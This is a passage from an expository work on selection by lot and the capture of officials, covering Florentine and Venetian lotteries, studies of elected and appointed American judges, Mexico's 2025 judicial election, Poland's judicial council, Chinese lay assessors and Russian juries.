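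Under the Medici the accoppiatori became a regular, though not constant, part of the system, and they did far more than fill the small bag. Chance decides who serves when a bag for three places holds a hundred names, but if it holds only four, all friends of the Medici, it does not matter to the family which three are drawn. The draw can still be held before witnesses and follow every rule about terms and relatives. Those rules hardly affected the Medici themselves, who seldom held office.

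Belloc and colleagues measured the change by matching records of draws from 1393 to 1479 with information on families' wealth and political allegiance. They find that the draw was as good as random before the Medici. Afterwards, a man's surname and faction predicted his chances of office much more strongly. Families close to the Medici gained many more places, and their opponents lost places or disappeared from government. The finding for the years before the Medici is compatible with Cavalcanti's complaint, because it shows only that nobody was rigging the draw itself.

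More than a hundred families, out of about five hundred, held office for the first time under the Medici, even though the regime had captured the government. Belloc and colleagues follow Nicolai Rubinstein, a historian of Medici rule, in treating this as a deliberate policy that met new taxpayers' demand for office and gained their loyalty in return. Wider participation and tighter control went together, so the number of people in a pool is a poor guide to its independence.

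Under the Medici, holding office also became more strongly associated with gains in wealth. Before then, each extra term went with a rise of about one percentile in a man's position in the city's wealth ranking. Belloc and colleagues test whether office caused that rise by using the luck of the draw, which gave some men more terms than others, and the effect falls to zero. The rise is 2.85 percentiles for terms between 1427 and 1456, a period that includes seven years before Cosimo's return, and 4.54 for terms between 1457 and 1479. These later figures can't prove that office caused the gains, because the men whose names came up were no longer a random selection. The evidence from public loans points the same way, however. The city had previously paid lenders of all factions about the same interest, but under the Medici it paid members of their faction significantly more.

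The lots continued with few formal changes until the Medici were expelled in 1494, though the draw for the Signoria mattered less after 1480, when a new Council of Seventy took over some of its powers. The regime that replaced the Medici created a Great Council of more than 3,000 members and in 1495 stopped drawing names from bags. The council chose office-holders through electors who could not take the posts themselves.

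### Did lots calm the factions?

Venice drew its first thirty electors by lot from the whole council, with no commission deciding who could be drawn. When a few men then chose others by vote, a lot soon removed most of those chosen, and a different group voted next. In Florence a commission's choices stayed in the bags for years, and no later vote corrected them. A Venetian faction therefore had to be lucky or strong in several groups in every election, while a Florentine faction needed to control only the scrutiny or, later, the accoppiatori.

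The rewards of office also differed. A doge had to pay state expenses out of his own pocket, and strict laws kept him from profiting from the office. Mowbray and Gollmann describe how a noble who didn't want the job might organize a faction to avoid it. The Florentine Signoria, by contrast, governed a city that was borrowing heavily from its own citizens. Venice may therefore have had a better record partly because its highest office was less worth capturing.

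Coggins and Perali argue that the voting rule used to elect the doge contributed to Venice's long stability, while Mowbray and Gollmann, like Molinari, say only that it may have. Their mathematics shows how the rules would treat a minority, which gives reason to expect less resentment among losing factions. The mathematics can't show that resentment would otherwise have brought the republic down.

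Comparisons between cities give some support to lotteries. Other Italian cities tried to avoid rule by a faction by appointing an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a limited time, but in some, such as Milan, this ended in one-man rule. Belloc and colleagues observe that cities with lotteries seem to have governed themselves for longer, though they call the link anecdotal. Florence weakens the case for lotteries because it kept its lottery and still came under the control of one family.

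Genoa is a harder case for defenders of lots. It was a maritime republic like Venice, but its rival clans were stronger, and more than once it had to call in outside rulers to keep order. Molinari draws on work by the political economists Avner Greif and David Laitin to argue that this difference in clan structure explains much of the contrast between the two republics. High voting thresholds force factions to negotiate, and among bitter enemies negotiation can end in civil war. In 1528 Genoa tried its own mixture of lots, nominations and votes, after reorganizing its ruling class into 28 groups that were supposed to be equally represented. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated the rounds, found that they distributed power with a heavy bias, and concluded that the reform could not have brought harmony.

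The influence may also have run the other way, with Venice's stability helping its procedure work. Three stubborn men among the first nine electors could have held up the choice of a doge indefinitely, yet no election stalled in more than five centuries. Since the rules allowed such a deadlock, the Venetians must have had other reasons to agree.

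## Elected and appointed judges: what the studies find

Researchers know more about American judges than about any other officials with sign-off power who aren't chosen by lot. Courts publish their rulings, the states choose judges in different ways, and several states have changed their method while the same judges stayed on the bench. By contrast, nobody can count how many Athenian jurors took bribes or how many Venetian electors sold their votes. American judges also approve some of the gravest acts of government. In states with the death penalty, for example, the highest court automatically reviews each death sentence, and the state can't execute anyone until that court has upheld the sentence.

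### Four ways to become a judge and stay one

Choi, Gulati and Posner (2007), in *Professionals or Politicians*, sorted the states into four groups by how they filled their highest courts between 1998 and 2000. The last column of the table gives the average time judges actually served.

| System | Who chooses the judge | How the judge keeps the post | States | Average years served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
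| Partisan election | voters, with parties on the ballot | another partisan election | 9 | 6.8 |
| Nonpartisan election | voters, with no parties on the ballot | another nonpartisan election | 13 | 7.0 |
| Merit plan | usually the governor, from a commission's list | a retention vote | 16 | 10.0 |
| Appointment | the governor or legislature | usually reappointment by the same people | 12 | 9.2 |

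In a retention vote, the judge has no opponent and voters decide only whether to grant another term. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, count 39 states where trial judges periodically stand for re-election and seven more where a legislature, governor or commission reviews them.

Only three of the twelve appointing states (Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island) gave their top judges tenure for life or close to it. Almost everywhere else, somebody could decline to renew an appointed judge's term. Most studies of "elected" and "appointed" judges therefore compare two groups who both need someone's approval to stay in office, and provide little evidence about judges with complete job security.

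A selection system can affect rulings by putting different people on the bench (a selection effect) or by giving the same people different reasons to rule one way (an incentive effect). A faction can use the first by choosing a judge who already agrees with it, and the second by making an undecided judge afraid of losing the job.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Courts overturned 11% of death sentences in 15 states that elect their justices and 26% in seven states that appoint them, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds*. But the two groups of states differ in other ways that could affect these rates. Prosecutors who seek death only for the worst murders send appeal courts fewer doubtful sentences than those who seek it whenever the law allows. Voters' views on punishment may also differ between the two groups, and juries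 are drawn from those voters.

Researchers deal with this in two main ways. Some compare judges within a single state, where everyone is subject to the same criminal code. Many of these studies also use courts that assign cases to judges at random, so a harsh judge's record does not simply reflect worse defendants, according to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago. Other studies look at judges who served before and after a state changed how it selects judges.

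### Prison sentences in Kansas and elsewhere

Kansas suits the first approach because it uses two systems at once. Of its 31 trial-court districts, 14 choose judges in partisan elections. In the other 17, a local commission nominates candidates for appointment, and the judges later face retention votes. The district's lawyers elect the lawyers on each nominating commission, and county commissions appoint the other members, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *District Judge Merit Selection*. Judges under both systems face the voters every four years.

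In *The Effect of Electoral Competitiveness on Incumbent Behavior*, Gordon and Huber (2007) compared the sentences given by judges who run in partisan elections with those given by judges who face retention votes. The judges in partisan districts sentenced more severely. Further tests led them to attribute the difference to the possibility of a challenger, rather than to partisan districts choosing harsher judges. Both kinds of judge answer to voters, but a judge in a partisan district may face an opponent who has an incentive to find a lenient sentence and advertise it.

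Such opponents are rare. Ballotpedia's *Kansas local trial court judicial elections, 2016* lists only five contested races for 124 seats that November, all for magistrate posts. That August, 17 primaries were contested. If Gordon and Huber are right, the chance of a contest changes sentences even though contests seldom take place. A group that wants harsher sentences may therefore need to campaign only occasionally to influence many judges.

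Kansas did not assign its districts to a selection system at random, which weakens the comparison. Voters in the merit districts approved that system, and places that prefer commissions may also differ in their views on crime. The comparison also doesn't show which group of judges gave the right sentences.

Lim (2013), in *Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials*, modeled judges' decisions to separate what they prefer from what they do to keep their jobs. According to an earlier version, *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges*, the model drew on Kansas sentencing decisions, election results and the judges' careers. Lim found that appointment brings sentences into line with voters' wishes through the selection of judges who think alike, whereas under election judges are selected less carefully and are kept in line by the fear of losing. Elected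 judges' sentences also varied far more, according to a summary of the study by Glaser (2012).

Consistency is usually a virtue in a court, but it would also be useful to a faction that controlled the appointments. Lim measured agreement with voters, and the mechanism she describes would work equally well for a governor who wanted something else. Under election, the faction would face more varied judges and would have to keep pressuring them. Her estimates depend on the model, since nobody can directly observe how much of a sentence comes from the judge's own views and how much from worry about the next election.

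Other studies test whether judges sentence differently as an election approaches. Huber and Gordon argue that most voters know almost nothing about a judge's record, so a single publicized case can decide an election, and that voters notice overly light sentences more readily than overly heavy ones. They therefore expect judges who want to stay in office to become harsher as the vote approaches. They found this pattern in data on more than 22,000 Pennsylvania cases from the 1990s and attributed at least 1,800 additional years of imprisonment to it. The study compares each judge's own sentences at different times, so differences between harsh and lenient judges can't explain the result.

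The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Dippel and Poyker, in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, collected data from several states that nobody had studied and found that elected judges in some of them did not change their sentences before an election. Differences in how competitive the elections were best explained the results. Judges in contested campaigns became harsher, while those in states with little competition for judgeships mostly did not. *Electoral Connection in Court* also reports that judges whose districts became more conservative kept sentencing as before and won re-election less often.

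### Death sentences on appeal

The law review article *Judges and the Politics of Death* opens by quoting the best-known warning about elected judges and the death penalty, from a 1995 dissent by Justice John Paul Stevens. Stevens wrote that judges who wanted promotion, or merely wanted to remain judges, had to "constantly profess their fealty to the death penalty", and he compared them to judges beholden to King George III.

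The most detailed test of this claim is *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014). It covers 2,078 death-penalty appeals decided by state high courts between 1980 and 2006. Individual judges cast 12,777 votes in these cases, 73% of them to uphold the sentence. Death-penalty cases are useful for research because the courts can't choose which appeals to hear. The study estimates public support for the death penalty in each state and year by combining national surveys with census data. It also accounts for the details of each crime, such as whether the victim was a police officer.

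Lawyers' groups had long regarded partisan elections as the worst system, and the American Bar Association ranked merit plans highest of the four. Canes-Wrone and colleagues expected nonpartisan ballots to be more dangerous than partisan ones, because voters can rely on a party label and ignore an attack advertisement, but without the label the advertisement may be all they know about the candidate.

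The results after 1986 supported them. Where only a bare majority of the public favored the death penalty, judges facing nonpartisan elections were 35 to 45 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence than judges facing partisan ones. By comparison, Republican judges were about 11 points more likely to do so than Democrats, and judges within two years of reselection were about three points more likely than others. Merit-plan judges were more than 17 points more likely to uphold death sentences than judges facing partisan elections, but this result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

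The 35-point figure comes from judges who served under both systems. Several states changed how they selected judges during the period. Arkansas and North Carolina, for example, moved from partisan to nonpartisan elections. Comparing the same judge's votes before and after the change rules out the possibility that the new system merely brought in tougher judges.

The courts also responded differently to public opinion. Under nonpartisan elections, a judge had close to an 80% chance of upholding a sentence whether public support for the death penalty was 60% or 85%. Under partisan elections, the chance was slightly above 50% when support was 60%, and it rose steeply as support grew. If seven judges voted independently and each had an 80% chance of voting to uphold, the court would uphold the sentence about 97% of the time. If each had a 55% chance, it would do so about 61% of the time. Real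 judges hear the same arguments and talk to one another, so the actual gap between two courts would be smaller.

In 1986 an interest group campaigned against three justices of the California Supreme Court, including Chief Justice Rose Bird, over their death-penalty votes, and all three lost a retention election. Before then, merit-plan judges upheld fewer death sentences than elected judges did, as the bar association would have predicted. The effects of the new campaigns appeared only afterwards and grew year by year. Most states had kept the same written rules for choosing judges, but organized groups had learned how to use them.

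Such a group doesn't have to care about the issue it advertises. Canes-Wrone and colleagues mention a 2004 race in which coal-mining interests wanted to remove a West Virginia justice because of his positions on business, but built their campaign around a ruling in a criminal case, and he lost. A judge who expects this kind of attack has reason to avoid both leniency toward criminals and decisions that anger rich companies.

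These results concern only the death penalty, on which public feeling runs high. No case arose in a state where most people opposed the punishment, so the study can't show whether public opinion would sway elected judges as readily toward mercy. Its findings on reappointment come mainly from Virginia and South Carolina, where the legislature decides whether to reappoint judges.

### The case for elected judges

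Written testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2025) questioned whether elections do harm by changing judges' behavior. If a judge refuses on principle to uphold any lawful death sentence, an election that makes her uphold one has forced her to follow the law. So a change in behavior before an election doesn't by itself show that the judge is behaving worse. This is a fair point about the average level of punishment but less convincing about timing, because the right sentence shouldn't depend on how many months remain until the judge's next election.

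Choi, Gulati and Posner expected to show that appointed judges were better than elected ones, but concluded that they might be worse. They studied 408 judges on the states' highest courts over three years and measured how much each judge wrote, how often courts elsewhere cited that work, and how readily the judge opposed colleagues of the same party.

Choi and colleagues found that judges chosen in partisan elections wrote about 50% more opinions a year than appointed judges, 31 against 21. (The paper also gives an overall average of 67, which doesn't fit those totals, so the ratio is more trustworthy.) Out-of-state courts cited appointed judges' majority opinions more often, an average of 0.87 times each against 0.57. They argue that the extra quantity more than makes up for the lower quality, but this holds only after they adjust for differences such as salaries and the size of the state.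 Without those adjustments, an appointed judge's work attracted more outside citations a year, 15.0 against 11.3 for a partisan-elected judge.

Their test of independence is the part that bears most directly on capture. For each judge they calculated

independence = (share of colleagues' majority opinions written by the other party) − (share of the judge's own opposing opinions aimed at the other party).

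An opposing opinion is a dissent, or a majority opinion that drew a dissent. If judges of the other party write half of a court's majority opinions, and 20 of a judge's 30 opposing opinions are against them, the judge's score is 1/2 − 2/3, or −1/6. A negative score indicates that the judge disagrees with the other party more than chance would suggest. The average score was slightly negative in every system: −0.019 for partisan elections, −0.027 for appointment, −0.030 for merit plans and −0.066 for nonpartisan elections. The differences between appointed and elected judges were too small to be statistically reliable.

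This test can detect loyalty to a party but would miss most other kinds of capture. A judge who regularly helped a large donor could have a perfect score as long as some of the colleagues who voted the other way belonged to the judge's own party. A judge who gave way to public anger about crime could also score perfectly, since judges of both parties have reason to fear that anger. Choi and colleagues did find that elected judges who had donated to political candidates were less independent than other elected judges, but they found no such pattern among appointed judges.

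They attribute their results mainly to the kind of person each system attracts. Two thirds of the judges in partisan systems had made political donations, compared with one in seven appointed judges. Appointed judges had typically attended more prestigious law schools, often outside the state. In this account, elected judges behave like politicians who try to give many people an adequate ruling, while appointed judges behave like professionals who want other lawyers to admire their work.

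Two later studies are less favorable to elections. In *To elect or to appoint* (2012), Matias Iaryczower, Garrett Lewis and Matthew Shum analyzed almost 6,000 criminal rulings by state supreme courts from 1995 to 1998. Justices shielded from voters had better information, were more willing to abandon their first view of a case, and made fewer mistakes. There is no list of correct rulings, so the researchers inferred the mistakes from a model of how judges on a panel vote, and a different model might give a different count.

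Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Electoral Institutions and the Performance of Public Officials*, used every state supreme court opinion from 1947 to 1994. In election years, judges facing nonpartisan elections produced less work, but judges facing partisan or uncontested elections did not. When a state replaced nonpartisan elections with uncontested ones, the quality of sitting judges' work improved, while replacing partisan elections had no such effect. The version published in 2021 found that new judges who arrived through nonpartisan elections or merit commissions wrote more frequently cited opinions than those who arrived through partisan elections. Nonpartisan elections thus seem to select somewhat better lawyers but also to distract them from their work as judges. The quality of an opinion doesn't measure its honesty, though, because a captured judge can also write well.

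*Elections improve support for state trial court judges in the United States* (Stone and Olson, 2024) reports a national survey experiment in which people preferred elected trial judges to appointed ones. The selection method made no difference to how legitimate they thought the courts were.

### Campaign money and the Wisconsin race of 2025

Judges who must win elections need money, and some of their donors have cases before the court. As evidence that judges favor their contributors, Choi and colleagues cite a 2006 investigation by Adam Liptak and Janet Roberts of the *New York Times*, which found that justices of Ohio's supreme court had voted for their contributors' side about 70% of the time over twelve years. That figure doesn't show whether donations changed the judges' votes or went to judges who already agreed with the donors. Choi and colleagues also compared their own independence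 scores for judges in the four states with the most expensive campaigns. Judges in Alabama and Michigan were less independent than average and those in Illinois and Ohio were more so, but Choi and colleagues considered the data too unreliable for a proper test.

Either explanation would give a donor a means of capture, if the donor can repeat it. The donor may be rewarding judges for changing their votes or helping like-minded candidates win, but only in the first case does a judge abandon an honest opinion.

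Spending on state supreme court elections has grown enormously. It totaled about $38 million across all states in 2009 and 2010, which Canes-Wrone and colleagues already thought remarkable. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent around $100 million or more on the April 2025 election for a single seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. That was roughly double the previous record for an American judicial election, set two years earlier in a race for the same court. About 2.4 million people voted, so the campaigns cost roughly $40 a vote. The election would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the majority on the seven-member court.

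The largest individual spender was Elon Musk, who with groups he funded put more than $20 million behind the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Musk's car company, Tesla, had sued Wisconsin that January over a law that bars manufacturers from owning dealerships, and such a case could eventually reach the court. Schimel still lost to Susan Crawford by about ten points, and opponents used Musk's involvement against him. But Crawford also had very large sums from her party and wealthy donors, so the result doesn't show that a candidate could have won without such backing.

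Wisconsin's judicial ballot is officially nonpartisan and carries no party labels, but in this race the parties still told voters, partly through advertisements, which side each candidate was on.

### Mexico elects its judges

Mexico went further than any American state in electing judges. A constitutional reform in September 2024 replaced the appointment of federal judges with popular election, starting with a vote on 1 June 2025. Voters were to fill about 2,700 federal and state posts, including all nine seats on a smaller Supreme Court.

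The reform used lots at two stages before the vote. In October 2024 the Senate drew numbered balls to decide which half of the lower federal judgeships would go on the ballot in 2025; the original plan left the rest for 2027. Then a committee from each of the three branches of government screened applicants, made a shortlist for each post and drew the final candidates from it. When the judiciary's committee stopped work because of a court order, the Senate held the draw for that committee's applicants.

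A sitting judge could therefore lose the job in a draw of numbered balls, without anyone having considered the judge's record. The second draw resembled the Florentine method of approving names and then pulling slips from a bag. President Claudia Sheinbaum's governing coalition controlled two of the three branches and so had great influence over who reached the shortlists. Drawing lots could stop the committees from choosing among the people they had approved, but it couldn't restore anyone they had left out.

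Only about 13% of eligible voters took part. The ballots were long, full of unfamiliar names and without party labels, and the reform barred parties from campaigning and banned public and private campaign funding. Printed guides known as *acordeones* ("accordions", Mexican slang for crib sheets) circulated before the vote and listed the numbers of recommended candidates. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on such guides. The federal electoral tribunal voted three to two to uphold the result, rejecting a proposal to annul the Supreme Court election because of the guides.

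The guides illustrate the problem that Canes-Wrone and colleagues found in nonpartisan elections, where voters with little information depend on whoever supplies some. They don't prove that anyone directed the outcome, since government supporters could have chosen the same names without help. Low turnout makes it easier for one group to decide the result. When 13 people in 100 vote, an organization needs only seven of them to follow its list for a majority. Mexico removed the expensive advertising that dominated in Wisconsin, which left the advantage with groups that already had members and local organizers.

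### Whoever appoints, and whoever promotes

Appointed judges don't campaign, but the studies suggest that those who need reappointment are less protected from political pressure than defenders of appointment claim. In the death-penalty data, judges who depended on a legislature or governor for reappointment responded to rising public support for the death penalty almost exactly as judges in partisan elections did. Canes-Wrone and colleagues think that the politicians who decide on reappointment pass on pressure from their own voters. Choi and colleagues describe work by Joanna Shepherd, who found that judges of either party tend to vote for the interests of the party that will decide whether they keep their posts. The tendency appeared under both election and reappointment, but it was stronger under election.

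A government can capture the appointing body itself, as happened in Poland. The Polish president can appoint only judges whom the National Council of the Judiciary has nominated. The council has 25 members, 15 of them judges, and until 2017 other judges chose those 15. In December of that year a law gave the choice to the lower house of parliament, where the Law and Justice party had a majority, and a new council took office in 2018. In 2021 both the Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights found that the council was not sufficiently independent of politicians. By then it had nominated many judges, including members of a new chamber that disciplined other judges. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but those judges remained in office, and a president allied with the party held up the new government's attempt to change the council back. As with the Medici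 and their accoppiatori, the party did not need to influence each judge, because it had changed who chose the nominees.

Elected judges are thus exposed to voters, donors and parties, while appointed judges are exposed to whoever appoints, reappoints or promotes them. A faction has to win over voters again at each election, but it may need to capture an appointing body only once if it can then change the rules about who appoints judges. Long terms are meant to free appointed judges from the people who chose them, but they also keep judges in office who were chosen by a faction that has captured the appointing body.

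### The missing comparison

None of these studies includes a judge chosen by lot, so they cannot show how randomly selected people would have ruled in the same cases. They can show that the prospect of reselection changes rulings, which supports one part of the argument for sortition. They cannot separate the effect of random selection from the effect of a short term.

The closest substitute is a judge in a final term, who, like a juror, does not face reselection. Canes-Wrone and colleagues tested whether judges nearing mandatory retirement voted more in line with their party's usual position on the death penalty, as they would if reselection had been holding them back. They found no reliable difference in their main analysis, but one did appear when they did not control for differences among individual judges and states, so the evidence is weak either way. Judges who have spent years trying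 to avoid attack advertisements may not change much in a final term, or the judges who stay on the bench that long may be those who never minded the popular position.

Choi and colleagues found a clearer change in how hard judges worked when they were about to retire. These judges wrote roughly a fifth fewer opinions than others, after allowing for experience and other differences. An official with nothing to gain from a faction may also have no incentive to work hard for the public.

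## Lay assessors in Soviet and Chinese courts, and Russia's return to juries

The studies of American judges did not compare them with anyone chosen by lot. Courts that seat ordinary citizens come closer to allowing that comparison. The legal scholar Marder distinguishes juries, which courts draw at random from the community and which decide apart from the professional judge, from mixed courts, where citizens and judges decide together. The Soviet Union used mixed courts for some seventy years, and China still does. Russia is the most useful of the three cases because it ran both kinds in the 1990s, with the same police and prosecutors.

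### One judge and two "nodders"

The Bolsheviks abolished the tsarist jury soon after they took power in 1917. They replaced it with a court of one professional judge and two lay assessors, called people's assessors. This court became the model for courts in Eastern Europe, Vietnam and China, as Thaman (2007) explains in *The Nullification of the Russian Jury*.

Soviet citizens elected these assessors rather than drawing them by lot. The court statute passed under the 1936 constitution made judges and assessors elective and let any citizen with the vote stand (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *The Court System*). Under the 1977 constitution, citizens elected assessors to terms of two and a half years by a show of hands, at meetings where they worked or lived. The party controlled the factory, farm and housing collectives that held these meetings, and everyone present could see who opposed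 its nominee.

The assessors had all the rights of a judge during a trial, and with two of the three votes they could convict or acquit over the judge's objection. But Soviet citizens called them "nodders", and legal experts told The Christian Science Monitor, for *In Russia, Jury Still Out on Trial by Jury*, that assessors followed the judge in nearly every case. This evidence comes from lawyers, many of whom wanted juries back, rather than from a count of votes.

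The acquittal rate, which was about half a percent in the Soviet era according to the International Reporting Project's *Rundown Jury*, is indirect evidence. Strong prosecution cases seem an unlikely explanation for so low a rate, because Thaman describes police work so poor that investigators often relied on coerced confessions. He also says assessors had few chances to acquit. A judge who found the evidence too thin would send the case back to the investigators for more, and if they found none, the case disappeared without a verdict.

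Judges, meanwhile, took instructions from party or local officials, who telephoned them about how a case should end. Russians called this "telephone law". In a 1988 survey that Thaman cites, 60 of 120 judges said an official had suggested an outcome to them within the past year. Another estimate was that the party interfered in 10 to 12% of all cases. An official who wanted a particular verdict therefore had to influence only the judge to get all three votes.

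Assessors were supposed to serve briefly, but at least some courts also broke this rule. In *Posokhov v. Russia* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights faulted a Russian court, still using the Soviet type of bench, whose assessors had sat for 88 days when the law allowed 14.

### Forty-two assessors in Shaanxi

Chinese communists borrowed the lay assessor system from the Soviet Union and tried it in the areas they controlled in the 1930s, according to *Forms of Lay Participation in Justice in Russia and China* (Gavrilova and Danshin, 2025). Mass trials replaced it during the Cultural Revolution, and a 1979 law restored it. In 2004 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ordered courts to pick the assessors for each case at random from a list of names. The same decision gave assessors the rights of judges and made the majority's vote decisive.

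In *Double Whammy*, Xin He studied how one court applied these rules. In 2012 he spent a month at a district court in Shaanxi, in western China, where he interviewed 11 assessors and eight judges. He then telephoned judges elsewhere to check whether the court was unusual. It had chosen its 42 assessors from 83 applicants, and 20 of the 42 belonged to the Communist Party, compared with fewer than one in ten Chinese adults. In the early years, when few people applied, many assessors had been judges' friends or relatives.

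The court ignored the rule about random selection. Assessors took part in 713 cases in 2011, an average of 17 per person on the list. The busiest assessor sat in 139 and the least busy in four. Nineteen of the 42 were listed as busy, pregnant or sick, but a random draw among the other 23 would still have given each about 31 cases and would almost never have given anyone 139. The official who ran the program called in people who were free, lived nearby and got along with the judges, and some judges asked for particular assessors by name. A study of a court in Sichuan province found the same pattern, with eight people handling about 60% of the cases that involved assessors.

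Pay helped keep the regulars coming. The court paid 35 yuan a case, for about two hours' work, in a city where the average resident earned about 60 yuan a day. That was little to someone with a good job but attractive to the retired and the unemployed. The pattern didn't change when the court doubled the fee in 2013.

Assessors usually learned of a case no more than one working day before the hearing, and they could not see the file, which the judge had already read. Most sat silently through the hearing. In a Chinese survey of 292 criminal cases, over 98% of assessors asked no questions.

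Judges and assessors hardly ever deliberated. Clerks wrote minutes of discussions that had not taken place, usually recording that the assessors "agreed", and the assessors signed them, sometimes after the court had announced its judgment. One clerk explained that collecting signatures early would be awkward because senior officials might still change the decision. A judge in another province said that his court had once kept a personal seal for each assessor so that it did not need their signatures. One Shaanxi assessor who had sat on more than 250 cases could recall two in which a judge had taken his advice.

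Xin He found only three occasions when an assessor had openly disagreed with a judge, one of them from 1991. The judge's view prevailed in all three. In one, two assessors insisted on a proper deliberation about the sale of a subsidized apartment and outvoted the judge. Days later the judge offered one of them a cigarette and told him that "the court leader" disagreed, and the assessor signed. The two assessors learned from the parties that the judgment had gone against their vote.

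In that case, one of the assessors was a friend of the defendant, and the judge suspected a favor. Control over assessors can also stop a litigant who has influenced one of them, though an honest draw would have made that influence harder to gain in the first place. In another case, the control clearly served the authorities. A township government had broken a lease because it had found a tenant it preferred, and its head had spoken to the court's president. Two assessors who knew nothing of this thought the government should pay for breach of contract. The judge cited their ignorance of "complicated political factors" as a reason not to deliberate with them.

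The assessors had reason to defer to the judges. One who suspected corruption explained why he hadn't reported it: "I still want to keep this appointment for a few more years!" The judges had reason to decide cases themselves, because their superiors could punish them for a wrong decision and counted their reversals on appeal, whereas nobody held an assessor responsible. The only judge in the court who regularly deliberated with assessors didn't care about promotion, and even he said they had never changed his mind.

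Richer courts in provinces such as Jiangsu and Guangdong could pay assessors to come back for a deliberation, but some kept control in other ways. A court in Hainan invited only one assessor per panel, so that the two judges always had a majority. A Guangdong court let assessors outnumber judges, but in fewer than ten of its 10,000 cases a year, mostly to pacify litigants who distrusted judges. This evidence comes from one month in one court and telephone calls, so it can't establish how common each practice was across China, though the Chinese-language studies that Xin He reviews point the same way.

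### The 2018 law, from the list to the vote

China's legislature adopted the People's Assessors Law on 27 April 2018 by 169 votes to none, with one abstention. NPC Observer's *People's Assessors Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Supreme People's Court as the law's main drafter. The law's aims include fighting corruption and choosing assessors who better reflect the population, according to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *Effects of the new Law on lay judges in China* (2019).

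The local justice bureau, working with the court and the police, first draws candidates at random from the area's permanent residents, at least five for every assessor the court needs. Candidates must be 28 or older and have finished secondary school, and the law excludes court staff, prosecutors, lawyers and people with criminal records. The bureau and the court then draw the assessors from those who pass the checks, and the local people's congress appoints them for five years.

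Less than 20% of assessors may be chosen another way, through their own application or an organization's recommendation. CGTN's *China passes people's assessors law* quotes a Supreme People's Court official who defended this exception by saying that many willing people never got chosen while some who were chosen refused. But in Shaanxi, willing volunteers filled the bench.

The court draws names from its list for each case, according to China Justice Observer's *Does the Jury Exist in China*. If that draw is fair and a fifth of the list came by the second route, a panel with two assessors will include at least one person from that route 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and both will be from it only 4% of the time (0.2²). So keeping the draw honest matters more than closing the second route.

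Panels have three or seven members. On a panel of three, assessors vote on everything, and when there are two of them they can outvote the judge. A panel of seven, used for cases with a large social impact, has three judges and four assessors. There the assessors vote on the facts but may only give an opinion on the law. The panel decides whether a question is one of fact or law, and China Justice Observer's *In China, What Can People's Assessors Do?* (2021) notes that doubtful questions count as fact. The four assessors could therefore find, against all three judges, that a man did not strike a blow, but if they find that he did, the judges alone decide which crime it was.

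These larger panels are rare. According to China Justice Observer, assessors had taken part in about 11.7 million cases by September 2022, while seven-member panels had heard more than 23,000. If both totals cover the same period, that is about one case in 500.

The new rules address much of what Xin He saw. Assessors generally can't serve a second consecutive term, so they have less reason to fear losing the post. Under a 2019 Supreme People's Court interpretation, each assessor is limited to roughly 30 cases a year, courts are to help assessors read the file, and the presiding judge speaks last in deliberations. Xin He's fieldwork predates these changes, so it can't show whether they worked. However, the law already required a random draw for each case when the Shaanxi court was ignoring it, and the courts that found the rules inconvenient then are the ones that must follow them now. Dawn's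 *People's assessors in Chinese judicial system* (2025) gives an official count of more than 341,000 assessors at the end of 2024, three times the number of judges, but that figure doesn't show how often assessors disagree with a judge.

### Russian juries and their acquittals

Russia restored juries in nine regions in 1993 and 1994. A new code of criminal procedure abolished the old mixed court and extended juries to every region except Chechnya in 2003 and 2004. Only defendants accused of aggravated murder and certain other grave crimes could have a jury, and they had to ask for one.

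The twelve jurors came from the voters' lists, and under the rules Thaman describes they deliberated without the judge. They answered a written list of questions about whether the crime took place, whether the defendant did it, and whether he was guilty. If they were not unanimous after three hours, a majority could decide, and a tie favored the defendant. The judge then had to base the judgment on their answers.

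In 1994 Russian juries acquitted in 18.2% of their cases, while other courts acquitted in about 1%. The cases differed, though, because juries tried only grave crimes, and defendants with a good defense had more reason to ask for a jury. The gap remained in 2005 even within the regional courts that held jury trials, where juries acquitted in 17.6% of cases and the overall rate, including jury trials, was 3.6%. Thaman attributes the difference to bad investigations and to jurors who believed defendants' claims that the police had tortured them into confessing. Defendants' choice of court probably accounts for some of it as well.

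### How the state responded

Prosecutors could appeal against an acquittal, and Russia's Supreme Court reversed acquittals far more readily than convictions.

| Year | Jury cases ending in acquittal | Acquittals reversed | Convictions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20.6% | 42.9% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 15.6% | 43% | 6.7% |
| 2003 | 15% | 24% | 5% |

Some reversals had good grounds. In one case the foreman had visited the crime scene on his own and persuaded the other jurors. Convicted defendants may also appeal weak cases more often than prosecutors do, which would lower the reversal rate for convictions. But many of the court's reasons were trivial. It annulled one acquittal because a clerk had misspelled an alternate juror's name, so the record seemed to show she had never taken the oath.

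The rules also gave prosecutors and judges a way to undermine acquittals. An American lawyer who fails to object to an error at trial usually can't raise it on appeal, but a Russian prosecutor could keep quiet and use the error later if the jury acquitted. In Ryazan's first jury trial, in 1994, the jurors returned a majority acquittal before the required three hours had passed. Neither the judge nor the prosecutor pointed this out, and the Supreme Court reversed the verdict. One judge told a researcher that he deliberately left evidence out of his summing-up to give the prosecutor grounds for objection. After a reversal, the state could try the case before a second jury, much as an American prosecutor can take a case to another grand jury.

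Even so, the figures in the table imply that roughly 9 to 12 of every 100 jury cases ended in an acquittal that survived appeal. That was about ten times the rate in the other courts.

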